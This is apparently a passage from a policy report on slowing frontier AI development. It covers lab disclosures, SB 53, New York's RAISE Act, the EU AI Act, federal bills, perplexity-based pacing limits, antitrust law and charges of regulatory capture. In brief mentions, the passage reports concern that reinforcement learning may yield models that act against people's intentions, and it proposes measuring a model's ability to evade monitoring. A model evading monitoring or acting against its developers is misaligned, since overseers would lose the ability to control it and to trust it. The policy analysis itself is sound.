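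Published figures might also help. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. If other labs published the same figures and evaluators checked them, labs would find it harder to hide a sudden shift of computing power towards more capable models.

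### What the law now requires

Williams and Freund report that voluntary safety frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

| Law | When it applies | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models and serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
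| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Similar to California's, with incident reports due within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act | Since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 | Test the most powerful models, reduce their risks, protect them from theft, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

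SB 53 makes a large developer's own framework binding. A company can be fined for ignoring a rule it has published or for making misleading statements about its compliance. But the company largely decides how strict the framework is, and can weaken it as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and did not prevent that change.

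Anthropic also keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties. Promises that appear only in the RSP, including those about competitors, may therefore remain voluntary.

The EU comes closest to making companies' promises to halt unsafe AI models legally binding. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI explains how companies can comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to continue with a model only if they judge its most serious risks acceptable. However, they write the criteria for acceptable risk themselves, and they can comply with the Act in another way.

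The American fines are tiny for a leading lab. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion is equivalent to about $1 million every eight minutes. At that pace, its annual revenue would be $68 billion and the maximum European fine would be about $2 billion, or 11 days of revenue. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market, which could cost a lab much more than a fine.

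Several of the most costly practices remain voluntary. None of the three laws sets a level of danger at which every lab must stop, requires labs to admit permanent outside evaluators, or makes them wait before using a new model for research. The laws therefore protect the practices that labs were already most likely to keep. They may still make a difference at companies that never published a framework, because failing to publish one can now be illegal.

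A law can also be repealed or overridden. In 2025, some politicians in Washington tried to block state AI laws without passing federal ones to replace them. Amodei opposed this, and Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that a federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas.

### Federal bills

Congress had not passed any of the three main proposals on frontier AI by 4 December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* in Transformer, an AI policy publication. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

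- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require government approval before a company released an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

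The SAFE AI Act would do the most to solve the two-lab problem, because it would bind both labs at once and have someone check that they comply. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but any bill would need either President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

### Proposals for a joint limit

In September 2026, Amodei proposed that AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would then seek a wider agreement that included authoritarian countries. On 30 November, he outlined a law for frontier labs covering risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside labs, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace the most advanced models. The speed limit might require a lab to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

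Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. They want "evolving limits" on how far AI can exceed human intelligence, and would require labs to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is too harsh if someone independent judges the safeguards, but fair if each lab judges its own.

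A joint limit requires a shared measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested perplexity earlier that month, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, with lower values meaning better predictions. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another, its perplexity is the square root of 2 × 8, or 4. Under Pachocki's proposal, labs would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor AI well enough.

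Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea but doubted that perplexity was the right measure. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports his main example. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 model did, but scored 137 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability, while o3 scored 149. A perplexity limit would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though GPT-4.5 was the weaker model.

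Kaplan also objects that a lab could avoid the limit by changing its training in ways that worsen the model's perplexity score without making it less capable. He adds that the limit would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. He suggests also tracking a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

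Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) share some of these worries in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* but still favour the limit. As an extreme example of gaming, they describe a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, yet its perplexity would be infinite because it gives some correct words a probability of zero. Auditors would spot that trick but might miss subtler ones.

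They also warn that labs would keep discovering better methods while the limit held. A lab that left the agreement could then use them all at once and quickly catch up to where it would have been without the limit. In the two-lab example, the reward for cheating would therefore grow over time.

Limiting the computing power that labs use to make AI more capable would address more of the problem, but labs would argue about which work counts. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) assume that companies will relabel their work to avoid a limit. They would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI.

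Every version has the same gap as the DNA-screening agreement if some developers stay outside it. Lifland argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. A limit on American labs alone would therefore probably not be enough.

### When antitrust law gets in the way

US antitrust law doesn't stop a lab from slowing down on its own. As Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn a few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, and judge most others by whether the benefits to competition outweigh the harms.

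Sharing safety tests or accident reports is therefore fairly easy to defend. A joint pause is legally much riskier because it limits output, as if carmakers agreed to build fewer cars. A federal law on joint research requires courts to weigh benefits against harms and limits the damages companies might owe, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead suggests that Congress amend the law to allow temporary pauses tied to specific dangers. Labs can also ask the Justice Department for its view of a plan in advance.

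*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (Huamani, 2026) describes a case that subscribers to the companies' chatbots filed in September 2026. They argue that the companies largely formed the agreement on 12 September, when Amodei published his proposals and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly backed them the same day. The subscribers say a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable, but they don't object to each company slowing down by itself.

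The lawsuit points to a problem with conditional promises. When one lab announces that it will delay if its rivals do, and they publicly accept, each is less likely to be undercut. But the clearer the offer and acceptance, the more they resemble an agreement. A law imposing the same delay on every lab would avoid this problem, because the labs wouldn't need to agree with one another.

### The charge of regulatory capture

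AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law so they could slow down together. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", or trying to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, described Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit.

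Amodei's best reply is that he has accepted some of these restrictions for Anthropic before any law required them. He also wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with AI regulations, which a company that only wanted protection would have little reason to ask for. But he also wrote that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and his critics suspect that keeping this advantage is his aim.

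Whether a rule protects the leaders depends more on its design than on their motives. A cap on the most capable models would help followers. If the cap were 174 points on Epoch AI's index, a lab with a score of 160 that gained 14 points a year would catch up in a year. A fixed cost would favor the leaders. If audits and evaluators cost every developer $20 million a year, Anthropic would pay about 0.03% of its current annualized revenue, while a company with annual sales of $100 million would pay 20%. SB 53 limits this effect by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.
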